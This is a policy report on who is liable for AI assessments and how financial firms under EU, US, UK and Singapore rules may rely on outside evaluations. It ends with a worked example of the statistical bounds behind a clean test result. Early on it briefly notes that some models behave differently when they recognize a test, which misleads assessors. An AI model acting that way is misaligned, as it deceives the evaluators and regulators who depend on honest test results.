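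### What the ruling means for AI assessors in the EU

The same reasoning would probably apply to notified bodies under the AI Act. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it requires these bodies to have insurance, but it does not give victims a claim against them, so national courts would decide whether victims can sue. A German court could well let a patient sue the body that carelessly certified AI in a medical scanner. Someone misidentified by a certified face-recognition system would have a less certain claim, because the harm might be to their reputation rather than their health.

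The duty to respond to warning signs may matter more for AI than it did for implants. A notified body that saw a series of complaints about misidentification and waited for its next scheduled visit would be in a worse legal position than TÜV was in Germany. An assessor can also be misled, as TÜV was by PIP, even when the developer is honest, because some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Under the German ruling, that general risk would not require special checks, but signs of such behavior in the model being assessed probably would.

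ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and external evaluators under the EU code of practice face less risk from such claims, because no EU statute makes them part of a compulsory check that protects users. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, will also give victims less reason to sue assessors. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault, but does not include notified bodies among the businesses it makes liable. But victims have more reason to sue the assessor when the manufacturer cannot pay, as in the PIP case.

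### How courts have treated credit ratings

American courts have often treated published credit ratings as opinions on matters of public concern, which the First Amendment protects. That protection weakens when an agency rates a product for a small group of investors. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings that agencies had given to selected investors in a private sale. In 2014 a California appeals court let the pension fund CalPERS pursue a negligent misrepresentation claim over similar investments. Standard & Poor's and Moody's later settled with CalPERS for about $255 million in total.

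An Australian appeal court went further in 2014 and held Standard & Poor's liable to local councils that had bought a complex security with its top rating. The agency had never dealt with the councils, but it knew that investors like them would use the rating.

An AI safety score that anyone can read for free resembles an ordinary published rating, so an American court would probably protect it strongly. An evaluator would be much more exposed to liability if a developer paid it to score a model for a few chosen buyers.

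### Liability in the new American laws

In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under California's SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's copy of the text. If the patient sued the developer of the dosing tool, the developer could present such an audit as evidence of care. The patient could reply that the auditor never tested doses for children, or that the developer ignored the auditor's findings.

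The rule is much weaker than the earlier proposal for SB 813, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes as letting developers earn a shield against liability. The rule applies to suits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI, so it would not normally help an evaluator sued over a careless report. SB 813 does not address the assessor's own liability, so the general law applies.

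The Illinois audit law sets no penalty for careless auditors, but it does not give them immunity. It rules out private lawsuits under the Act, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, but that probably would not stop someone from suing an auditor for ordinary negligence. Under a separate Illinois accountancy statute, someone other than the client can generally sue a licensed accountant over professional services only if the accountant committed fraud or knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence that person. An AI laboratory doing the same audit without an accounting license would not have that protection.

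The FRONTIER Act would change the general law far more. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a licensed IVO would be immune from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk that materializes in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted:

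- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification;
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had complied with its legal obligations would not be liable.

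Oddly, the immunity would apply even if an IVO deliberately falsified a report and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody. The property owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids knowing misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply only to developers. The IVO could lose its license, and its staff might face prosecution under the general law against lying to the government.

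The immunity also applies only if a catastrophe happens. Suppose an IVO carelessly raises a false alarm, the government suspends a safe model for a month and the developer loses $500 million. The immunity would not cover the developer's claim, so the IVO would depend on its contract or other legal defenses. An IVO could therefore face more financial risk from raising a false alarm than from missing a real danger, when it should be the reverse.

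If an accounting firm holds the license and hires METR as a subcontractor to run the tests, the firm has immunity, but METR may not. The bill makes a subcontractor "stand in the place of" the IVO for its obligations, but grants immunity only to licensed organizations.

### Does immunity undo the license?

A license is supposed to make its holder answerable to people outside the contract, and immunity removes one of the main ways to do that. The immunity is easy to overlook because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, expects reputation and the threat of losing their license to keep IVOs rigorous.

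Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would owe victims almost nothing. Losing its license would hurt an IVO, but an official has to discover the bad work first. Lawsuits can help uncover bad work, because claimants have a reason to investigate and courts can order the production of documents. The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk.

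The best argument for immunity is that hardly anyone would do the work without it. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carelessly missing a $10 billion disaster. If a court made it pay the whole loss, its expected liability would be $10 million a year, half its income. Specialist AI policies cover at most around $50 million, so it could not insure most of that risk.

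This serious problem affects some assessors more than others. A small laboratory with $30 million can lose only $30 million, however large the judgment. A big accounting firm might lose billions, so it has more reason to stay away. Full liability could therefore leave the work to organizations that could not pay a large judgment. But auditors and notified bodies accept demanding work without this kind of immunity, and TÜV Rheinland survived years of litigation over PIP.

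Congress could limit liability instead of almost abolishing it. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million, but sets no cap for gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. A similar cap for IVOs, perhaps set as a multiple of their fees, would make ordinary mistakes insurable and still give assessors a reason to be careful. Even if Congress kept the immunity for honest mistakes, it could let people sue over property losses caused by deliberate lies. It could also protect IVOs that raise a false alarm in good faith.

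## Duties of regulated firms that rely on outside assurance

A bank that relied on a careless AI evaluation may be able to sue the evaluator, but it will struggle to use the evaluator's mistake as an excuse with its supervisor. Financial regulation rests on a non-delegation principle, under which a regulated firm, such as a bank, insurer or investment firm, may pay outsiders for work such as testing and auditing but still answers to its supervisor for the result. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies this principle to technology. Under Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), firms that buy technology services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for their legal obligations.

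A regulated firm cannot transfer its responsibility to an outside assessor by contract, mainly because a supervisor has power over the firm and often none over the assessor. A supervisor can fine a bank or withdraw its license, but an AI evaluator usually has no license. If a bank could transfer its responsibility, nobody under supervision would be responsible for the work.

Outside assurance can help a firm a great deal even when the firm remains liable. If a lender's AI tool unlawfully charges women higher interest rates, the lender has broken the law even if the tool was certified. But if the lender had read a good evaluation and acted on its warnings, it would have a much better case for a smaller fine, and its managers could better defend themselves against claims of carelessness.

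The table shows how five sets of rules apply the principle when a firm has an outside report on an AI tool. Much of the content is supervisory guidance, so "should" would often be more accurate than "must".

| | US banks | UK banks | EU financial firms | US insurers | Singapore financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May an outside report count as evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for important functions it may not be the only evidence over time | Yes | Apparently, with extra testing if the vendor discloses too little |
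| What must the firm check about the author and scope? | Expertise, independence, and coverage of the service and subcontractors | Whether the work meets the bank's own standards and covers the service | The author's aptitude, the standards, the coverage and the date | Whether the auditor is qualified and the vendor meets its obligations | Whether the vendor has disclosed enough |
| What must it test itself? | The tool's performance in the bank's own use, though an outsider may do the work | Its own use of the tool, with its own outcomes | What its risks require; it must keep the right to audit and test | Errors, drift and unfair discrimination | The tool in its own use, with its own data |
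| What must it record? | Its models, vendors and checks | Its models and outsourcing contracts | All its technology contracts | A written AI program and its checks on vendors | Its AI systems and their risks |
| Who answers for the decision? | The board and management | A named senior manager, as well as the board | The management body | Senior management, under the board | The board and senior management |

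### American banks

From 2011, American banks managed "model risk" under a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

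Under the new guidance, banks should still validate models they buy, which means checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits. "Internal or outside parties" may do the validation. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but they apply the same principles.

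An AI evaluator could therefore validate a model for a bank, but it could not meet all of the agencies' expectations alone. The agencies want banks to subject models to "effective challenge" by people with the right expertise, enough independence and the influence to bring about changes. An outside evaluator may have more expertise and independence than the bank's own staff, but it cannot order the bank to stop using a model. Someone inside the bank needs that power, and the bank must oversee the evaluator's work.

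The guidance is much less useful to a bank that wants to buy a chatbot, because it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a vendor's conventional credit-scoring model but not Claude or GPT, the kind of system that METR and Apollo Research test. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these systems under the general rules. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

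The guidance is not binding. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. A bank could lawfully skip validating a minor marketing model, but it would be unwise to skip validating one that estimates its loan losses.

Guidance from the same three agencies, issued in June 2023, fills much of the gap. It covers all third-party relationships, from cleaning contracts to AI subscriptions, and sets out what a bank should do before signing a contract, during it and when it ends. The agencies treat ISO certificates and accountants' reports on a vendor's controls as useful evidence, but the bank should check what each document covers. If a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its model but not the subcontractor that stores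 customers' conversations, the bank needs other evidence about the subcontractor.

An evaluator that the bank hires is a third party, so the bank should look into its competence, finances and security before giving it customer data. Reading a report on METR's website presumably does not create a third-party relationship. It also gives the bank no right to ask METR questions or see the evidence behind the redactions.

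The 2023 guidance suggests that a bank keep records such as a list of its third-party relationships, the results of its investigations and its reports to the board. Neither text requires one named person to sign for the decision to rely on an outside report.

### British banks and their senior managers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out principles on model risk in SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks, mostly large ones, that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model includes models with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that writes summaries or advice. The American definition covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates".

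A British bank that buys a model should satisfy itself that someone has validated it to the bank's own standards. It should check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the model and monitor the results. For example, a fraud detector trained on American card payments might do well in an evaluation but miss fraud by British bank transfer. An evaluator without the bank's payment records would be unlikely to discover this.

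A separate PRA statement, *SS2/21*, covers outsourcing. Some of its detailed expectations do not apply to other purchases from third parties, but the PRA's Fundamental Rules do, so a bank's AI subscription is still subject to supervision if the bank classifies it as a software purchase. In a material outsourcing arrangement, a bank may use certificates and audit reports as evidence, but it may not assume that they are sufficient. It has to read them and decide whether they cover the service it depends on.

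According to the trade association UK Finance's *PRA SS2/21* (2022), banks must keep a register of their outsourcing arrangements and notify their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), if they are considering alternative means of assurance. A bank that wanted to accept a published evaluation in place of its own audit of an AI developer should probably notify the PRA too. The PRA has updated SS2/21, but the revised version is not yet in effect.

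The UK differs most from the United States in making individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the regulators approve a bank's most senior managers, and each has defined responsibilities. SS1/23 asks a bank to make one of them responsible for its whole system for managing model risk. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

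A failed IT migration at TSB, a British retail bank, shows how this works when a manager relies on a vendor's assurances. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform that SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built and would run. The platform failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts properly. Some problems lasted until December.

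Before the move, SABIS had assured TSB in writing that it was ready. SABIS depended on many suppliers, and some of them had confirmed only what they expected to achieve, not what they had already tested. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the outsourcing properly. Abarca should have looked harder at the basis for SABIS's assurance. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

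Abarca's case did not involve AI, but a bank's managers could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer. A statement such as "we will test the new version for data leaks before release" is a promise, and a manager who treats it as a test result is in roughly the same position as Abarca. An independent evaluation would be better evidence than SABIS's letter, because SABIS was vouching for itself. The manager would still need to show that the bank had read the report, noticed its limits and followed up on them.

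### Certificates and audit reports under DORA

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has the most detailed rules on how a firm may use an outside report. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses since January 2025. It covers digital services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis, which almost certainly include access to an AI model over the internet.

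The strictest rules apply to technology that supports "critical or important functions", those whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. These rules could easily cover a model that approves payments but would not cover one that drafts the staff newsletter.

For these functions, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) lists the ways in which a firm can check its provider. It can carry out an audit itself, appoint a third party, join other firms in a pooled audit or, where appropriate, use certificates and audit reports that already exist. Under Article 8, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, the firm "shall not over time rely solely" on such certificates and reports. It may use them only if it:

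- is satisfied with the provider's audit plan;
- makes sure that they cover the systems and key controls it has identified, and the relevant legal requirements;
- assesses their content thoroughly and checks that they are not out of date;
- makes sure that future versions will also cover the key systems and controls;
- is satisfied with the aptitude of the certifier or auditor;
- is satisfied that the author worked to widely recognized professional standards and tested whether the key controls operate effectively;
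- has a contractual right to ask for changes to their scope;
- has a contractual right to carry out its own audits and pooled audits.

An accountant's type 2 report on a developer's controls fits these conditions well, but a type 1 report does not, because the accountant has not tested whether the controls work. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can satisfy the condition on standards, but the firm would have to find out separately whether the auditors tested the controls it cares about, because a one-page certificate does not include that information.

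METR's reviews of Anthropic probably would not qualify as a substitute for an audit, however good they are, because METR uses its own methods instead of a widely recognized standard and a bank has no right to ask it to widen the scope. The bank could still read the reviews as background.

The answer changes if the bank itself hires METR. METR would then be an "appointed third party", and the eight conditions would not apply because they cover only existing certificates and reports. DORA would still require the bank to check that an auditor of complex technology had the right skills. METR could therefore run the same tests and produce stronger evidence for the bank's supervisor, simply because the bank had chosen the scope and kept control of the work. The developer would have to give METR access, which is why DORA requires firms to secure audit rights in their contracts.

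Firms must also keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. The management body, usually the board, carries the final responsibility.

### Lenders and insurers as users of high-risk AI

The EU AI Act adds duties for a "deployer", the organization that uses an AI system in its work. From December 2, 2027, they will apply to a lender that uses AI to judge whether individuals can repay a loan, and to an insurer that uses it to assess risks or set prices for individual life and health policies. The deployer must:

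- follow the provider's instructions;
- put competent people in charge of human oversight;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and keep its logs.

Before first using such a system, the lender or insurer must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and notify a public authority of the results. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update anything that has changed. The law rarely lets a firm reuse a vendor's work so expressly. Reuse is sensible here because two lenders using the same system may pose similar risks to applicants, though a lender with many recent immigrants among its customers may need to do more.

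The CE mark on a credit-scoring system normally rests on the provider's own declaration, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A lender that wants an independent assessment must pay for one or ask whether the provider already has one. If the lender later substantially modifies the system, it may legally become the provider and have to do the conformity assessment itself.

### American insurers

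State regulators oversee American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin reminds insurers that the laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, including AI they buy.

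The regulators want each insurer to have a written program for managing AI, run by senior management who answer to the board or one of its committees. The program should include testing for errors, bias and drift (loss of accuracy as conditions change). An insurer that uses a vendor's AI should investigate the vendor and, where appropriate, negotiate a right to audit it or to receive audit reports from "qualified auditing entities". The bulletin does not define that phrase, so an accounting firm, an AI laboratory or a consultancy might qualify.

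Under the bulletin, regulators can ask what an insurer did to confirm that its vendor complied. An insurer that never exercised its right to an audit, or that filed an audit report without reading it, would have little to show them.

The NAIC has also considered regulating the vendors. In late 2025, one of its groups published a draft framework that would have companies that supply data and models for pricing and underwriting register with state regulators. Regulators with questions about a model now often have to go through the insurer, which may not know the answers. Registration would let them ask the vendor directly. It would not prove that a vendor's model was fair, so the insurer's duties would probably remain much the same.

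### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so Singapore does not have the American gap for generative AI. Boards and senior managers must set a risk appetite and make clear who is accountable. *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

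Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* explains that, under the consultation draft of November 2025, a firm would test third-party AI in its own use case and with its own data. If the vendor disclosed too little, the firm would do extra tests to compensate. An outside evaluation could presumably supply some of the missing information, but a general test of a model would not show how the model handles a Singaporean insurer's claims. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* adds that MAS proposed higher standards for AI in lending, underwriting and financial advice.

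Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives firms until October 2027 to have oversight and risk management systems ready, and another year for controls over the life cycle of AI systems. Tan says MAS will consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents.

### When official status changes the answer

A license or accreditation mostly saves a firm work in checking whether a report's author is competent and independent. If UKAS has accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, a bank has good reason to accept that the certifier is competent and impartial, and can focus on the scope of the certificate. With an unknown AI testing laboratory, the bank would have to look into the staff, their methods and their ties to the developer. Neither a license nor accreditation shows whether an AI tool suits the bank's customers.

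A vendor's official status makes even less difference to its customer's duties. EIOPA's *3501*, an answer from the EU authority for insurance and pensions, concerns a mobile network operator that also sold cybersecurity services. The operator was already subject to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, and asked whether it had to accept DORA's contract terms as well. EIOPA replied that the operator's status under NIS2 did not affect the customer's duties. A developer that pointed to California's designation of its assessor would very probably get the same answer.

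The law sometimes requires a particular professional's signature, as with audited accounts. An American insurer's reserves need an actuary's opinion, so an AI evaluator can only contribute to the work behind that opinion.

Florida has gone much further in one narrow field, the computer models that insurers use to estimate hurricane losses. A state commission has reviewed these models since the 1990s. It publishes detailed standards and sends specialists, including a meteorologist, an engineer and a statistician, to examine each model at the company that built it. When insurers justify their prices to the regulator, they must use methods or models that the commission has accepted and may not adjust the results to suit themselves. The commission's review largely settles whether a model is acceptable, but insurers must still justify the rest of their prices.

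The commission's review works because it assesses the models for a single purpose and can compare them with more than a century of hurricane records. An AI model can change every few months and serve thousands of purposes, so a general certificate could not do the same job. A state might be able to certify a narrow tool, such as one that estimates roof damage from photographs.

### Can small firms test AI?

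Small firms have reason to object to rules that require every firm to understand the AI it buys. A credit union with 40 employees cannot examine how OpenAI trained a model, and OpenAI has little reason to negotiate with it. Such rules may therefore push small firms toward paperwork or away from useful tools. Larger firms also object. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, supported the aims of Singapore's draft but considered parts of it burdensome and duplicative.

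Supervisors reply that their expectations depend on a firm's size and risks. The American guidance on model risk leaves out most banks below $30 billion, DORA has a principle of proportionality, and Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists risk-proportionate application among MAS's main expectations. This helps firms with minor uses of AI, but it is less helpful to a small bank that wants AI to approve loans, because a rejected applicant faces the same danger whatever the bank's size.

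Regulators also hold small firms responsible when something goes wrong. In 2019 British regulators fined Raphaels, a small bank, about £1.9 million over its outsourcing of payment card services. Its card processor had failed for more than eight hours on Christmas Eve 2015, and the bank had not properly understood the processor's plans for such a failure.

Supervisors also point to pooled audits, in which several customers of the same provider share one audit. European financial firms have audited cloud providers this way for years through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. EIOPA's *DORA 252* confirms that firms may appoint an independent third party for a regular joint audit. But each firm's management body must approve the auditor, scope, frequency and method, and each firm must keep the right to carry out its own audit.

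Suppose a thorough evaluation of a customer service model costs $600,000. One small bank could not justify that, but 60 banks could pay $10,000 each. Each bank could then have staff check the model's answers to 300 questions from its own customers, which would take 25 hours at five minutes per answer. The staff might find that the model misstates the bank's overdraft fee, which the evaluator would have no reason to check, but they would probably miss a flaw that lets attackers trick the model into revealing account data, which the evaluator might find.

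The complaint is therefore right about testing frontier models for hidden dangers, but much weaker about testing an AI tool in everyday use. Before a small firm lets a model answer questions about fees, it needs to know whether the answers are correct, and nobody is better placed to check. It does not need to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The sample of answers it checks would still probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, so it should also monitor complaints after launch.

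Pooling audits has drawbacks. If 60 banks share an auditor and the auditor misses a weakness, all 60 remain exposed to it. The banks must also agree on what to test, and the largest may set the scope for the smaller ones. EIOPA's condition that every management body approves the audit formally protects a small member, but if it withholds approval, its only real alternative may be a separate audit it cannot afford.

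Shared tools can also lower the cost. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes a set of resources that MAS produced with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, covering generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of AI. A small insurer could start from these resources instead of paying a consultant to write a testing plan from scratch. However, the group was made up of leading firms, so some of the material may assume a larger staff than a small insurer has.

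The hardest case is a developer that refuses to let anyone audit it. Under DORA, a firm that cannot get audit rights should not use the service for a critical or important function. A small firm has little power to change the developer's mind, though a group of 60 has more. The EU can also oversee the most important technology providers directly. Its first list of these providers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the main AI developers were added, supervisors could use legal powers that small banks lack to question them on behalf of every customer.

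## A worked example: a bank reads an evaluation report

Supervisors expect banks to check the AI they buy. The following case shows how a bank might do it. The bank, the vendor and their figures are invented.

An American bank receives 200,000 applications for personal loans a year. It wants a vendor's language model to triage them, which means sorting each one into a queue for quick approval, ordinary review or probable refusal. The vendor supplies three documents:

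- A report by an unlicensed evaluator establishes that the model made no serious errors on 1,000 test applications.
- An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes that a certifier found the vendor's AI management system met the standard, within a stated scope.
- An insurance policy establishes that an insurer will pay the policyholder for covered losses, up to a limit.

Only the evaluator's report helps the bank estimate how often the model will sort applications wrongly. The evaluator counted an error as serious if the model put a creditworthy applicant in the refusal queue or fast-tracked someone who could not afford the loan. The bank should compare that definition with its own concerns before it looks at the numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if a test does not measure what it claims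 to. Here the evaluator checked which queue the model chose but not its reasons, which matter because American lenders must tell rejected applicants why.

### How many errors a clean test can miss

A model can pass 1,000 tests and still make mistakes. The bank can calculate the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result:

1. Call the true rate of serious errors p. The chance that the model sorts one application without a serious error is 1 − p.
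2. If the cases are independent, the chance that it sorts all 1,000 without one is (1 − p)^1000.
3. The bank looks for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time, so it sets (1 − p)^1000 equal to 0.05.
4. The answer is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent.
5. At that rate, the model would make about 600 serious errors in 200,000 applications.

The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 600. A shortcut gives almost the same answer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to divide 3 by the number of patients when an operation had not yet gone wrong for any of them.

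If the model had made three errors, the bank would find the error rate at which three or fewer errors would occur 5 percent of the time. That rate is about 0.77 percent, or roughly 1,550 errors a year. The upper limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval for the same result is higher, at 0.87 percent, because the interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side instead of 5 percent on one.

Only 50 of the test cases concerned recent immigrants, who make up 5 percent of the bank's applicants. The same formula with 50 in place of 1,000 gives a much weaker result.

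| Test result | 95 percent upper bound | Serious errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 1,000 cases | 0.30 percent | About 600 in 200,000 |
| 3 errors in 1,000 cases | 0.77 percent | About 1,550 in 200,000 |
| 0 errors in 50 cases about recent immigrants | 5.8 percent | About 580 in 10,000 |
| 0 errors in 3,000 cases | 0.10 percent | About 200 in 200,000 |

Nearly all of the 600 possible errors could therefore fall on recent immigrants. If the model failed only with them, the other 950 cases could not have revealed the problem.

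Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs about 2,995 clean cases to rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent. A model with that rate would make 200 serious errors a year at this bank, but it would have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 tests without a serious error. Kaur also defends such tests, because 299 clean cases are enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent. The vendor's report is therefore strong evidence, if the report's assumptions hold, that the model will not make 2,000 serious errors a year.

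The bank should distrust a report that gives the result as "0 percent, plus or minus 0". *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the usual formula for error bars shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right. It recommends the Wilson interval, which suits proportions, or a Bayesian one. The choice of method matters most for small groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, with 50 cases, a common resampling method captured the true value only 88 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent. The Wilson interval reached 95 percent.

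### Related cases and poor grading

The calculation assumes the 1,000 cases are independent, but evaluators often write a few dozen templates and vary the details. A model that sorts one version correctly will probably sort the others correctly too. To adjust for this, Kaur divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 40 templates, 25 versions of each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 cases then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 percent, or 2,000 errors a year. This is an approximation, and a formal report should model the correlation directly.

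Repeated runs cause the same problem. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 counted harmful results in 4 of 328 prompts, although the model had answered each prompt five times. The bank should ask whether "1,000 cases" means 1,000 different applications or 200 applications run five times.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator noticed every serious error. If an automated grader caught only 80 percent of them, the bound would rise from 0.30 to 0.37 percent, or about 750 errors a year. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The bank should ask for the results of that check.

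### Did the evaluator test what the bank will use?

The evaluator tested version 3.1 of the model, but the vendor now sells version 3.2. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, found new formatting failures when users moved between versions of Claude. One piece of database code passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the version had not changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) focuses on this second problem, in which a model's configuration changes under the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that lets outsiders detect a change as small as a single step of extra training, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and only 23 percent of the services checked on one large platform supplied them.

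The bank should ask for a new test of version 3.2 or run its own, and the contract should require the vendor to announce changes. The bank should also keep 300 past applications that the current version sorts correctly, and rerun them every month and after each update. If an update raised the error rate to 1 percent, those 300 cases would have a 95 percent chance of revealing it, but they could easily miss a smaller rise.

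The evaluator also used the vendor's standard prompt and English-language applications from large cities. The bank will add its own lending policy to the prompt, and it has many rural and Spanish-speaking customers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the population of similar questions. The 0.3 percent bound applies to the population the evaluator sampled. If the bank's applicants differ from that population in ways that matter, the bound does not apply to them, however many cases the evaluator ran. Princeton researchers who studied 14 frontier models cite growing evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and results in real use.

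The bank's best response is to draw 1,000 of its own past applications at random and run them through the model with its own prompt. Loan officers should decide the right queue for each application without seeing the model's answer. At 15 minutes per application, this review takes 250 hours, which a bank of this size can spare.

It should also test for unequal treatment, which an error count can miss. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications, each pair with the same finances but different neighborhoods. Three of the models refused applications from minority neighborhoods significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth showed almost no gap in its decisions but still gave more reasons for refusing applications from minority neighborhoods. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably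 help and sometimes widened the gap.

The gaps may be smaller here because that study's prompts stated each neighborhood's minority share, which a bank could leave out, and its models were far weaker than today's best. The bank can still copy the method by running each application twice and changing only the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues urge caution about their two smallest groups, of 44 and 57 pairs, so the bank should not draw conclusions from 50 recent immigrants either. It should add several hundred applications from that group to its own test.

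The test applications may also have been in the model's training data, especially if the evaluator took them from a public dataset. In July 2026 NIST launched a program that tests models on data hidden from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The bank should ask where the applications came from and whether the vendor saw them before the test. If the evaluator cannot rule that out, the bank should give the result little weight and rely on tests with its own applications, which have never been public. Its contract should bar the vendor from training on those applications so that the bank can use them again in the next test.

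### Payment, access and permission to rely

The vendor paid for the evaluation and chose to show it to the bank. Suppose the model's true error rate is 0.2 percent, or 400 serious errors a year. A single test of 1,000 cases has a 14 percent chance of finding no serious errors. If the vendor orders five separate tests and shows customers only the best one, the chance that at least one test finds no serious errors is about 52 percent.

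*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may believe future work or continued access depends on favorable findings, so even an honest evaluator may feel pressure. The bank should ask the vendor for every evaluation of this model. It should ask the evaluator how much of its income comes from the vendor and whether the vendor could have blocked the report. If either refuses to answer, the bank should treat the report as sales material.

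The vendor refused to let the evaluator inspect the model's internal workings or the error logs from other lenders. Internal access can matter for fairness. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applicants, with the same finances but names associated with different races, to study both a model's decisions and the mechanisms behind them. The bank can partly make up for the lack of internal access by running its own paired tests. The missing error logs are a bigger problem, because the logs would show what has already gone wrong. The bank should ask for them directly. If the vendor refuses again, the bank should start with a small share of its applications and have staff check a sample of every queue.

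Finally, the evaluator states in the report's terms that it wrote the report for the vendor and accepts no responsibility to anyone else. The bank can still use the report as evidence, but it should ask the evaluator for a reliance letter. If the evaluator declines, the bank should assume it could not recover its losses from the evaluator, and negotiate better protection from the vendor. The insurance policy does not replace that protection, because the vendor is the policyholder.

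### The entry in the model file

The Federal Reserve does not apply its guidance on model risk to generative AI, but the bank can still follow its advice on documentation, which includes tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. After the checks, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Vendor's triage model, version 3.2, with the bank's prompt of January 11, 2027 |
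| Permitted use | Sorting personal loan applications into three queues; a loan officer decides every refusal |
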